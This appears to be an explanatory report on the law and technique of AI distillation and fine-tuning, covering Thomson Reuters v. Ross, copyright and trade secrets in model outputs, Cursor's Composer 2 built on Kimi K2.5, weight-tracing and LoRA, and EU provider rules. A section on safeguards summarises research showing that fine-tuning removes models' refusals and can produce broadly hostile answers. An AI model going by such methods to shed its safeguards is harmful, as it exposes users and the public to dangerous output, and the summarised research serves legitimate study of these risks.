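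Suppose a headnote stated that a landlord must return a deposit within 30 days. The question in the memo might be whether a landlord must return a deposit within 30 days, and the "great" answer would usually be the passage Westlaw had linked to the headnote. This is supervised learning, with the question as the input and the grades as the labels. Westlaw's editors had already done much of the labelling by matching points of law to passages.

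Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Ross closed early the next year because of the cost of the lawsuit, but the case continued.

### Why Ross lost

Ross's main defence was fair use, which in US law permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original.

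Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge hearing the case in a Delaware trial court, largely left these questions to a jury in 2023. On 11 February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes. Ross's own expert had found 2,830 headnotes whose wording closely matched the memo questions but differed a lot from the court decisions. Bibas compared the texts and kept the ones for which he thought no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. They correspond to about 9 per cent of the memos.

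Bibas decided two fair use factors for Ross, the nature of the work and the amount taken, but he thought the other two mattered more. Bibas found an effect on both the market for legal research and a potential market for AI training data (Ballard Spahr, 2025). He cautioned that the ruling concerned only non-generative AI (Sterba, Savare and colleagues, 2025, *Federal Court Rules Against ‘Fair Use’ Defense for AI Training*).

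The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the decision on 29 September 2026. It was the first US appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

Ross argued that the headnotes weren't original enough for copyright. The court disagreed, because the editors had chosen which point each headnote would cover, which facts to include, and how to express the point briefly. It left open whether a headnote that simply repeated a judge's words would qualify.

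The most important argument for AI developers was about purpose. Ross pointed out that its users never saw the headnotes, which it used only in training. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court's reply that this "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use". But the court considered Ross's use "minimally transformative", meaning it barely gave the material a new purpose, because both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law.

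*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains how the court dealt with earlier cases that had allowed copying. Google scanned whole libraries, but its search tool served a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books. Software companies had needed to copy rivals' code to make programs work together. Ross, by contrast, could have written its questions from the ten million decisions, which were free to use. The court said, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

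The appeals court also disagreed with Bibas about the amount taken, and decided that factor against Ross. Ross said it had used only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That is about 22,000, so Ross must have counted more than the 2,243 headnotes in the ruling, which are about 0.008 per cent of the total. The court treated each headnote as a complete work and saw no need for Ross to copy any. The market factor was easier to decide, because Ross had advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw and some law firms had switched.

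Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording if there are very few ways to express an idea. The objection is reasonable for headnotes, because there are few ways to state a legal rule accurately in one sentence. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights-holders, disagrees, and Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, expects the court's reasoning to apply beyond search engines.

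Ross asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports. The court refused on 2 December 2026, and Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to Faisal (2026), *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*. The Supreme Court accepts only a small share of such requests.

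### How closely the case resembles distillation

Ross did much of what Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of doing. It couldn't get permission, so it went through an intermediary, collected questions paired with answers, and trained a product to compete with the source. On appeal, Ross didn't dispute that it was responsible for its contractors' copying, so the Third Circuit didn't have to decide the point. A court might well also hold a developer responsible if it got its data through a reseller.

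According to Brinsa, a footnote in the opinion describes Ross's attempts to get into Westlaw, some of them deceptive. Ross tried to use the login of a law firm that had invested in Ross, after being told that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee asked about an account while posing as a lawyer in solo practice, and another used a student account without revealing his employer. The court said that if good faith still matters in fair use, this conduct counted against Ross.

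But the court protected the wording of the headnotes, which Ross used to write its questions. In distillation, the teacher's answers are usually the valuable part, whereas the answers in Ross's memos were passages from court decisions, which anyone may copy. If LegalEase had written all the questions in its own words and used only Westlaw's links to find the best passages, Ross might have learned almost as much and faced a much weaker claim. Thomson Reuters could still have argued that its selection of passages was original, but copyright in a selection is narrower than copyright in text.

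The larger difference is that people wrote the headnotes. The court found them original because of the choices editors made. If Thomson Reuters had used a language model to write them and hadn't edited the results, Ross could have copied all 2,243 word for word and the copyright claim would probably have failed.

*First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) lists other ways the case is unusual: Ross's system wasn't generative, the headnotes were less creative than novels or songs, and the two products competed more directly than usual. The direct competition makes the ruling more relevant to distillation than to most copyright lawsuits against AI companies, because a chatbot trained on Claude's answers competes with Claude much as Ross competed with Westlaw.

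### Copyright in a model's answers

US copyright law requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the US Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose only listed author was a computer system. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Most chatbot answers do involve a person, who wrote the prompt. But the Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability* (January 2025) that, with current technology, prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. People can still claim copyright in changes they make to the output, in a creative arrangement of it, and in any of their own writing that remains recognisable in it. A distiller who has a program send thousands of prompts and saves the replies adds little that would qualify.

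The provider's claim to authorship looks even weaker. If a user who writes a detailed prompt doesn't control the wording enough to be its author, it is hard to see how a company that never read the prompt could control it more, even though its employees chose the training data and may have written example answers that influenced the model's style.

Copyright also protects expression, not ideas or methods. A student model that learns from Claude to check its arithmetic before answering has learned a method. But the training dataset contains copies of Claude's text, so if that text had a human author, making the dataset could infringe copyright even though the student's weights look nothing like Claude's.

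The contracts that give customers ownership of outputs don't change this, since a customer can't receive a copyright that doesn't exist. If a customer posts one of Claude's answers and a stranger copies it, US copyright law probably gives neither the customer nor Anthropic a claim against the stranger.

Other people may have copyright claims, though. Saved conversations contain users' questions, and sometimes their essays or code. If SenseTime bought conversations from data vendors, as Anthropic alleges, the people who typed those questions may have better claims than Anthropic. A songwriter could also have a claim if a teacher model reproduced their lyrics and a distiller saved them.

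The US law against breaking digital locks applies only when the lock protects a copyrighted work. A provider that encrypts its model's hidden reasoning may therefore be unable to use that law against someone who extracts it, because the reasoning may not be copyrighted.

British law is different. Since 1988 it has protected some computer-generated works that have no human author, and it treats the person who made the arrangements for creating the work as the author. With a chatbot, that could be either the user or the provider. The British government has considered abolishing this protection.

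### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

Trade-secret law doesn't require a human author. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner has to show that the information is valuable because other people don't know it, that the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and that somebody obtained, used or disclosed it wrongfully.

A closed model's weights easily meet the first two conditions. But distillers don't obtain the weights, and an ordinary answer isn't secret from the customer who paid for it, so the provider has to identify some other secret. Hidden reasoning is the best candidate, because providers already take steps to protect it. Another possibility is the model's behaviour as a whole, which no single customer sees.

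The provider must then show that the developer used "improper means". The Act's definition includes "misrepresentation" and breaching a duty to maintain secrecy, but excludes reverse engineering, which means studying a product to find out how it works. The Supreme Court called reverse engineering fair and honest in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974). A company that wants protection against it can apply for a patent, but the company must then publish its invention, and the patent eventually expires. If trade-secret law also stopped competitors from studying a product they had bought, companies could get much of the benefit of a patent without publishing anything.

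Distillation resembles reverse engineering in that a developer sends inputs, observes outputs and builds something that behaves similarly. So a developer who opens an account honestly and trains on the visible answers has a good defence to a trade-secret claim, even if the training breaks the contract.

Deception can defeat that defence. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, on which most state trade secret laws are based, says a person must acquire the product "by a fair and honest means" before reverse engineering it. A developer that got access by pretending to be a university would have trouble meeting this condition.

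Breach of contract alone is less certain to support a trade-secret claim. A competing-model clause limits what the customer may build but doesn't require the customer to keep anything secret. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California rejected a trade-secret claim against a company that had allegedly broken a licence by reverse engineering a rival's software. The provider might have a stronger claim if the contract expressly made the hidden reasoning confidential.

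The amount of information taken can also matter. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a bot had taken more than 43 million life-insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the appeals court in Atlanta held that taking so many could still be improper because no person could have collected them by hand. The court later upheld a judgment for Compulife.

This helps AI companies, but less than it first appears to. Compulife's website was for people comparing prices, while an API is for software that sends large numbers of requests, and the provider charges for each one. A court may find it hard to call a million requests improper if the provider would have sold as many to someone else. AI companies therefore seem to have a stronger argument based on deception than on volume.

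If a trade-secret claim did succeed, it could be worth more than a contract claim. The court can make the defendant hand over its gains, and the liability caps in the provider's terms don't protect a developer that never agreed to them.

### False accounts and stolen credentials

Fraud and computer misuse laws deal mainly with how someone got access. A person who opens an account with a stolen payment card may have committed a crime even if they delete every answer.

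CNAS defines unauthorised access broadly, to include getting around technical, contractual, geographic and identity controls and using false credentials. US law doesn't treat all of these alike. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't broken this law, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose.

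On that reasoning, a customer with a genuine account who trains a competing model has probably broken a contract but not computer-misuse law. Using another customer's stolen API key is different, because neither the provider nor that customer authorised the access.

False accounts fall between these cases because the provider issued the login, but only in response to a lie. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fictitious profiles on job websites to test for discrimination. A federal court in Washington held that this wouldn't violate the Act, even though it broke the websites' terms. A provider that checks identities before granting access has a better argument than a website where anyone can register, because the check does more to restrict who can get in.

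The provider's position improves again once it has banned a developer. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that a company acted without authorisation when it kept using Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. A developer that returned under new names after a provider closed its accounts could face a similar claim. The provider would have to prove that the same developer was behind the new accounts, which is difficult when resellers mix several customers' traffic.

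One part of the Act can apply regardless of who owns the answers. It covers unauthorised access with intent to defraud when the person obtains anything of value, and use of the computer itself counts as something of value if it is worth more than $5,000 in a year. A large distillation campaign would easily exceed that amount.

The federal wire-fraud law doesn't require unauthorised access to a computer, but it does require a scheme to get money or property by lying over electronic communications. The victim doesn't need to lose money. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a contractor who had lied to win public painting contracts but did the painting. So paying Anthropic the full price wouldn't necessarily protect a distiller from conviction.

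However, prosecutors would have to show that the distiller was trying to obtain money or property. The distiller paid money and received text, so prosecutors would have to argue that the answers, or access to the model, count as property for this purpose. The Supreme Court has accepted confidential business information as property, which might cover a model's hidden reasoning. Whether it covers an answer that any paying customer could receive is less clear.

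Providers' best claims against the campaigns they describe are therefore fraud and computer misuse, but these claims would not apply to a developer that opened one account under its own name.

### A court that protected a model's weights

A company that copies another company's model weights faces much greater legal risk than one that only trains on the model's outputs. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court decided a case about a visual effect that turns a person's face into a cartoon character in Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. According to the National Law Review, Douyin had trained the model behind the effect on characters that artists drew by hand. A similar effect later appeared in B612, an app from the Beijing company Yiruike.

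The court compared the two models and found them nearly identical in their architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, the parts of a network that process small areas of an image. Yiruike provided no evidence that the models differed substantially.

The court upheld an earlier judgment against Yiruike under Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, not under copyright law. Article 2 is a general rule that requires businesses to act fairly and follow business ethics. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) describes the ruling as the first in China to hold that a model's structure and parameters are competitive interests under that law. Mondaq's *The Evolving China's Judicial Practice in Anti-Unfair Competition* explains that the court gave weight to the work Douyin had put into training and improving the model, and to the fact that Yiruike's effect could replace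 Douyin's.

Comparing weights wouldn't work against a distiller, but the rest of the reasoning could apply, because a distilled model can also replace its teacher by taking advantage of somebody else's training. Chinese law could then offer American companies a better claim than American law does. But Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so it might struggle to show that a Chinese rival had taken its customers there.

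American law has a much narrower equivalent. In 1918 the Supreme Court stopped a news agency from rewriting the Associated Press's reports and selling them as its own, although copyright didn't protect the news in them. What the agency did closely resembles distillation. But later courts have confined the rule mostly to very recent news, because the Copyright Act overrides most state-law claims about copying.

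An American company whose weights were stolen would normally sue under trade-secret law, because copyright in weights is doubtful when a training program sets them automatically. Trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, but taking a secret file doesn't qualify as that.

### Companies that trained on other people's work

Many people see American AI companies' complaints about distillation as hypocritical. The companies trained their models on books, articles and websites, mostly without asking the authors, and defended this by saying that a model learns from text without replacing it. If learning from a novel doesn't require permission, it is hard to see why learning from a chatbot's answer should. The distiller arguably has the better case, because a chatbot's answers, unlike novels, usually have no human author or copyright, and the distiller may have paid for each one.

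The fair-use rulings support part of this argument. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup held that using books to train Claude was fair use. He compared the authors' complaint about competing works to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for Meta, but only because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm. He thought that training without permission would often be illegal, because models could flood the market with competing works.

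AI companies could first reply that a distilled chatbot is a direct substitute for its teacher, while a chatbot trained on novels is a different kind of product from a novel. Alsup used the same distinction to explain why Ross had lost and Anthropic won, and the Third Circuit's reasoning also supports it. But authors would reply that a model that can write thousands of romance novels competes with the people who write them. If higher courts adopt Chhabria's view of market harm, the distinction will help AI companies much less. This discussion also assumes that model outputs are protected by copyright, but most of them probably aren't.

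A better reply is that fair use may allow someone to learn from a work, but it doesn't oblige the owner to supply it or allow the learner to get it by fraud. Alsup made a similar distinction in Anthropic's own case. He accepted training on books that Anthropic had bought and scanned, but not its downloading of more than seven million pirated copies for a permanent library. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims.

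That reply is consistent, but it limits what the companies can complain about. Under it, they can object to false identities and stolen cards, but not to a developer that trains on Claude's answers after finding them on a public website. They must also hold their own data collection to the same standard, and the pirated books show that Anthropic hasn't always met it.

Accusing the plaintiff of hypocrisy is unlikely to work as a legal defence. US courts can refuse an injunction to a plaintiff with "unclean hands", but the plaintiff's misconduct normally has to be closely connected with the dispute. A distiller that opened accounts under false names would have trouble persuading a judge that Anthropic's treatment of novelists excused doing so.

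The consistency argument is much more serious for contracts. If AI companies can forbid customers to train competing models on their answers, publishers and websites can presumably forbid AI companies to train on their pages. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it had collected users' posts for training in breach of Reddit's user agreement. Anthropic disputed the claims. As with the posts on X, a company whose program reads a public page may never have accepted a contract. But an AI company that argues for strong enforcement of its own terms also supports the case of websites that want to enforce theirs against it.

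## Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5: fine-tuning another company's open weights

If a developer has published a model's weights, another company can build on the model by downloading them and continuing the training, instead of distilling it. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the programming tool Cursor, did this with a Chinese model in early 2026, but at first it didn't tell customers whose model it was.

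### How the base model came to light

Anysphere released Composer 2, a model that writes and edits code inside Cursor, on 19 March 2026. The company advertised "frontier-level coding intelligence" and mentioned further training a base model, but didn't name it. The House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) wrote in a letter to Anysphere that an outside developer examined Cursor's API traffic within hours of the release and found an internal model name. The name pointed to Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI had released with open weights in January. VentureBeat quotes the developer as calling Composer 2 "just Kimi K2.5 with RL".

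Cursor confirmed the connection within hours. Lee Robinson, a vice-president, said about a quarter of the total compute went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi.

Moonshot responded by congratulating Cursor. In a statement that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot said Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". So the complaint was about disclosure rather than unauthorized use. Cursor named Kimi K2.5 in its announcement of Composer 2.5, which uses the same base.

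### What Cursor added

Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) says Cursor chose it partly for its speed and partly for its results on internal tests, including how well it predicted Cursor's own code.

Cursor first continued Kimi's pretraining on mostly code, and finished that stage with a short round of SFT. To check whether this was worth doing, the team gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of further pretraining and then put each version through the same RL. The versions that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards after RL.

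The second stage was RL on programming tasks, in an environment that closely imitated real Cursor sessions. The reward depended on whether the code was correct, how concise it was and whether it followed good engineering practice. Cursor added smaller rewards and penalties, such as a penalty for creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished.

The method resembles DeepSeek's GRPO, but Cursor left out the step that divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This matters when rewards include small penalties. Suppose four attempts are all correct, but one is slightly too long, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99. GRPO would give the long attempt an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had scored zero, while Cursor's method gives it −0.0075.

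Cursor also used a little distillation. To speed up inference, it trained extra layers to predict several tokens ahead, using the main model's probabilities as the target.

The results, in per cent, depend a good deal on who tested the base model:

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, self-reported | none | 73.0 | 50.8 |
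| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4, tested by Cursor | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of software problems, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points higher than Kimi K2.5 when Cursor tested Kimi itself, but only 0.7 points higher than the score Kimi's developer reported. The biggest gain, 25 points, was on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work. That is the work Cursor wanted the model to do, so the gain is real, but it doesn't mean Composer 2 was that much better at programming in general.

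Cursor's share of the compute has since risen to 85 per cent for Composer 2.5, according to Cursor's *Composer*. These figures are a fairly good answer to the "just Kimi with RL" remark, but compute measures effort, not how much each side contributed to the result. In DeepSeek's case, the later training made up only about 5 per cent of the spending on R1, though it accounts for most of R1's ability in competition maths. A share of 75 or 85 per cent also doesn't show that Cursor could have made the model without Kimi.

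### Whether Cursor had to display Kimi's name

Moonshot published K2.5 under the MIT licence with one added condition. A company must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in the user interface of any commercial product that uses the model, or "any derivative works thereof", if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

Cursor had a little over a million daily users, far below the first threshold, but meeting either one is enough. The newsletter Natural 20 put Cursor's reported revenue in March at $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month. A firmer figure comes from SpaceX, which completed its purchase of Anysphere on 14 August. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) reports from SpaceX's financial filing that Cursor brought in $608 million between then and the end of September, or more than $20 million every two days.

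Composer 2 also seems to be the kind of product the condition covers, since Cursor made it by changing Kimi's weights. On the published licence alone, Cursor should have displayed the name. Cursor's best defence is the partnership through Fireworks, because a separate agreement can replace a public licence's conditions. Moonshot said the use was authorised but didn't mention attribution, so its statement doesn't settle whether it had waived the requirement. Cursor named Kimi in its announcement of Composer 2.5, but the licence requires the name to be displayed in the program.

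Moonshot tightened its terms in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. According to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), a company that runs a "Model as a Service" business now needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. The old test was based on one product's monthly revenue, so the new one reaches much smaller companies. The terms for people who already have K2.5 don't change.

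Harvey, a legal technology company, trained its Tenet model on top of K3 despite the new terms, according to Fortune (2026). Harvey sells software to lawyers rather than access to a model, so it has a better argument than a hosting company that the rule doesn't cover it.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so the original model's licence can apply to the fine-tuned model. It also leaves evidence of the model's origin, which anyone who has both sets of weights can look for by comparing them number by number.

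A common measure is cosine similarity. For two lists of n weights, u and v, it is

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squares. Identical lists give 1. Two unrelated lists centred on zero usually give something within a few multiples of 1/√n. Language models store most of their weights in large matrices. One with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million numbers, so chance alone would produce a similarity of about 0.0002.

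Now suppose that fine-tuning changes the matrix by half its original length, in an unrelated direction, which is a great deal. The similarity is still 1/√1.25, or 0.89, thousands of times what chance would produce. RL usually changes weights much less than that. In Composer 2's RL stage, the changes from one training step compressed to a few gigabytes, whereas the full model takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight. (Those are the changes from a single step, and the further pretraining probably moved the weights more than RL did.)

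Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could reorder or rescale its internal units without changing its answers. A tester would then have to match up the units before comparing the weights, which is more work but often possible. Comparing only summary statistics is less reliable, because two models with similar designs and training might have similar statistics without sharing any weights. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of basing its Pangu Pro model on Alibaba's Qwen, because the spread of the weights followed a similar pattern from layer to layer in both models. Huawei denied the accusation.

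The same test does not detect distillation. Comparing weights would show that DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B descends from Llama, but not that it was distilled from a DeepSeek model.

Composer 2 may derive partly from Claude as well as from Kimi. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude, and the House committees connected that accusation with Cursor's choice of Kimi. If Moonshot trained K2.5 on Claude's answers, Composer 2 inherited some of what K2.5 learned from them. Moonshot could prove that Composer 2 came from Kimi by comparing the models' files, but Anthropic couldn't prove Claude's contribution that way.

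The test needs both models' weights, and Cursor has not released Composer 2's, so an outsider had to rely on a model name that Cursor had left visible. In a lawsuit, a court could order a company to hand over its weights for comparison.

### Training a small add-on

Cursor updated all of Kimi's weights during reinforcement learning. Few companies can afford this, because training software has to keep several extra numbers in memory for every weight it adjusts. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids most of that extra memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones.

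Let W be one of the model's matrices, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here A has r rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the change. The number r is called the rank. At rank 16, A and B each contain 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, so training adjusts 131,072 in total, or one for every 128 in W.

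When the model runs, A reduces the 4,096 numbers passing through this part of the network to 16, and B expands them back to 4,096. The add-on can therefore change the output in only 16 independent directions, which is often enough for a new style or a narrow task. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins.

A company can store the add-on, called an adapter, as a small separate file, and a host can serve many customers' adapters with one copy of the base model. The adapter contains none of the base model's weights but is useless without them. It could therefore be unclear whether a licence that covers "derivative works" applies when a company distributes only its adapter and leaves users to download the base model themselves.

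The company can also add BA to W permanently, which removes the extra computation. A merged model is unusually easy to trace to the original, because subtracting the original matrix from the new one leaves a matrix of rank 16, apart from rounding errors. The difference between two unrelated models would practically never have such a low rank.

### Who controls a fine-tuned model

Cursor could train Kimi however it liked because it had the weights. It now uses customers' interactions with Composer as a reward signal and releases improved versions several times a day. A company that fine-tunes through a provider's API has far less control.

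The customer has even less influence in reinforcement fine-tuning, because it supplies only prompts and a grader. This method can suit a company that is able to recognise good work but has few examples of it. The grader may also be commercially sensitive, since it sets out what the company considers good work.

| Type of access | Who holds the tuned weights | Who sees the training data | What the provider can revoke |
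|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning open weights | The customer, and any host it hires | The customer, and possibly the host | Future versions and support, but not existing copies |
| Fine-tuning through an API | The provider | The provider | The tuned model and the training service |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning with the customer's grader | The provider | The provider, which also gets the prompts and usually the grader | The tuned model and the training service |

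A company that holds a model's weights can have another company run the model. During RL, Cursor sent each update to Fireworks, which ran the model in the United States and Europe. Moonshot doesn't need to receive any of a programmer's code in such an arrangement. Airbnb similarly runs customised Qwen models on American computers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of the two committees' November report. An assistant built on these models handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts.

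In late 2026, companies can choose from many models with open weights. Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu publish their weights, and Nvidia, Google and OpenAI do so for some models, but the committees found that six Chinese models ranked above the best American one. Thomson Reuters, which won the case against Ross, has built a document-review model on Qwen for tasks it previously gave to Claude.

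Fine-tuning through an API is harder to get from the leading American developers. OpenAI is winding down its service, including reinforcement fine-tuning. In 2024, Anthropic let customers fine-tune a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon's cloud. Google has offered supervised tuning of Gemini on its own cloud. Amazon added reinforcement fine-tuning in December 2025, starting with one of its own Nova models. Customers of these services can tune only the models the provider selects, which often don't include the newest one.

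### What fine-tuning does to safeguards

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and fine-tuning changes the same weights that store this tendency. As with distillation, training on examples without refusals can therefore weaken it.

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on very few harmful examples could remove much of the safety protection from both an open model and one that OpenAI offered for fine-tuning. Training on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the protection, though less, so a company can make its model less safe without meaning to.

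The effect can also spread well beyond the subject of the training data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time on a set of unrelated questions chosen for the test. This behaviour disappeared when the prompts in the training data asked for insecure code for a class on security, so the flawed code alone wasn't the cause.

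A more recent case is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu with strong hacking abilities. The committees report that modifications costing an estimated $4,400 cut its refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. Its safeguards weren't strong to begin with. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but they acknowledge that the model's abilities can help people defend their systems.

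A provider that hosts fine-tuning can limit the damage by checking who the customer is, screening the training file and testing the tuned model before anyone uses it. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, it screened customers' files with automated moderation. Screening works best on openly harmful examples and would have more trouble with ordinary data or subtly flawed code. With reinforcement fine-tuning, the provider also has to inspect the grader, because a grader that rewards the wrong answers can produce a harmful model even from harmless prompts.

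The most robust control is probably a separate classifier that checks requests and answers while the model runs. Fine-tuning the main model doesn't change the classifier, and the customer can't switch it off. With open weights, the user decides whether to run a classifier.

The provider of a hosted model can withdraw it for everyone if it turns out to be dangerous, but Moonshot can't do that with Kimi. K3's weights are a 1.56-terabyte download, and within hours of their release seven companies were offering the model through OpenRouter. Those companies' copies would still work if Moonshot deleted the original file. Moonshot could sue a company that broke the licence, but it would first have to find the company, and a ruling in one country wouldn't remove copies elsewhere.

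The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the China committee compare this with Huawei telephone equipment, which Congress set aside $5 billion to replace. They argue that equipment is easy to locate, while a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. The comparison makes sense for tracing models but less so for replacing them. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses.

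Open weights also protect users, because the developer can't recall the model. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights or China restricted exports of new models, Cursor could keep running Composer on the copy it has, though it may not want to for long. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Cursor, which SpaceX renamed Grok Build on 30 November, is training its next, much larger model from scratch.

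## Who is the developer of a fine-tuned or distilled model under EU, California and New York law

Moonshot and Cursor both trained the model that became Composer 2. Their agreements can settle what they owe each other, but safety laws also have to identify a developer, who must document the model, assess its risks and report accidents. The EU, California and New York do this mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. New York's legislature also included a clause that explicitly covered distilled models, but the state deleted it before it took effect.

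### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is roughly the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model has "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

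The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, set out the Commission's interpretation. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

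A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Compute grows with the number of weights and the number of tokens, and ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights doesn't change how many there are, so the threshold is a third of the original number of training tokens. If the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, the company would have to fine-tune on more than 5 trillion to exceed it.

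Some modifiers don't know the original compute and can't estimate it. Their threshold is a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk, and otherwise a third of 10²³. (The Commission normally treats a model that generates text as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations.)

Cursor says it supplied three-quarters of Composer 2's compute. That is three times the compute used for Kimi K2.5 and nine times the threshold. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it is the provider, though its documentation and training summary need to cover only its own changes. If Kimi K2.5 has systemic risk, the Commission would presume that Composer 2 does too, and Cursor would have to notify the Commission and take on the additional duties.

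The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would reach the threshold. A company that fine-tunes a model through an API may not count as the modifier. The Commission decides this case by case and considers who controls the weights. In OpenAI's fine-tuning service, OpenAI controls them.

The rule applies only when one company modifies another's model. Anything the original provider does after the main pretraining run counts as part of the same model, so in EU terms DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are one model. Suppose a different company had turned V3-Base into R1 and spent the same amount as DeepSeek did. That would have been about 5 per cent of the base model's cost, far below the one-third threshold, yet the AIME score would have risen from 15.6 to 79.8 per cent, which is surely a significant change in capabilities. The Commission could still call the company a provider, because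 compute is only an indicator, but the company could reasonably reply that it had followed the guidelines.

### How the EU counts a teacher's work

A student model usually gets its weights from one model and its training text from another. The one-third rule compares the new training with the original training of the model that supplied the weights. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, was trained on text from R1 but is a modification of Alibaba's Qwen, which supplied its weights. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples were a tiny fraction of Qwen's pretraining data, so by the Commission's indicator Alibaba, not DeepSeek, would still be the provider.

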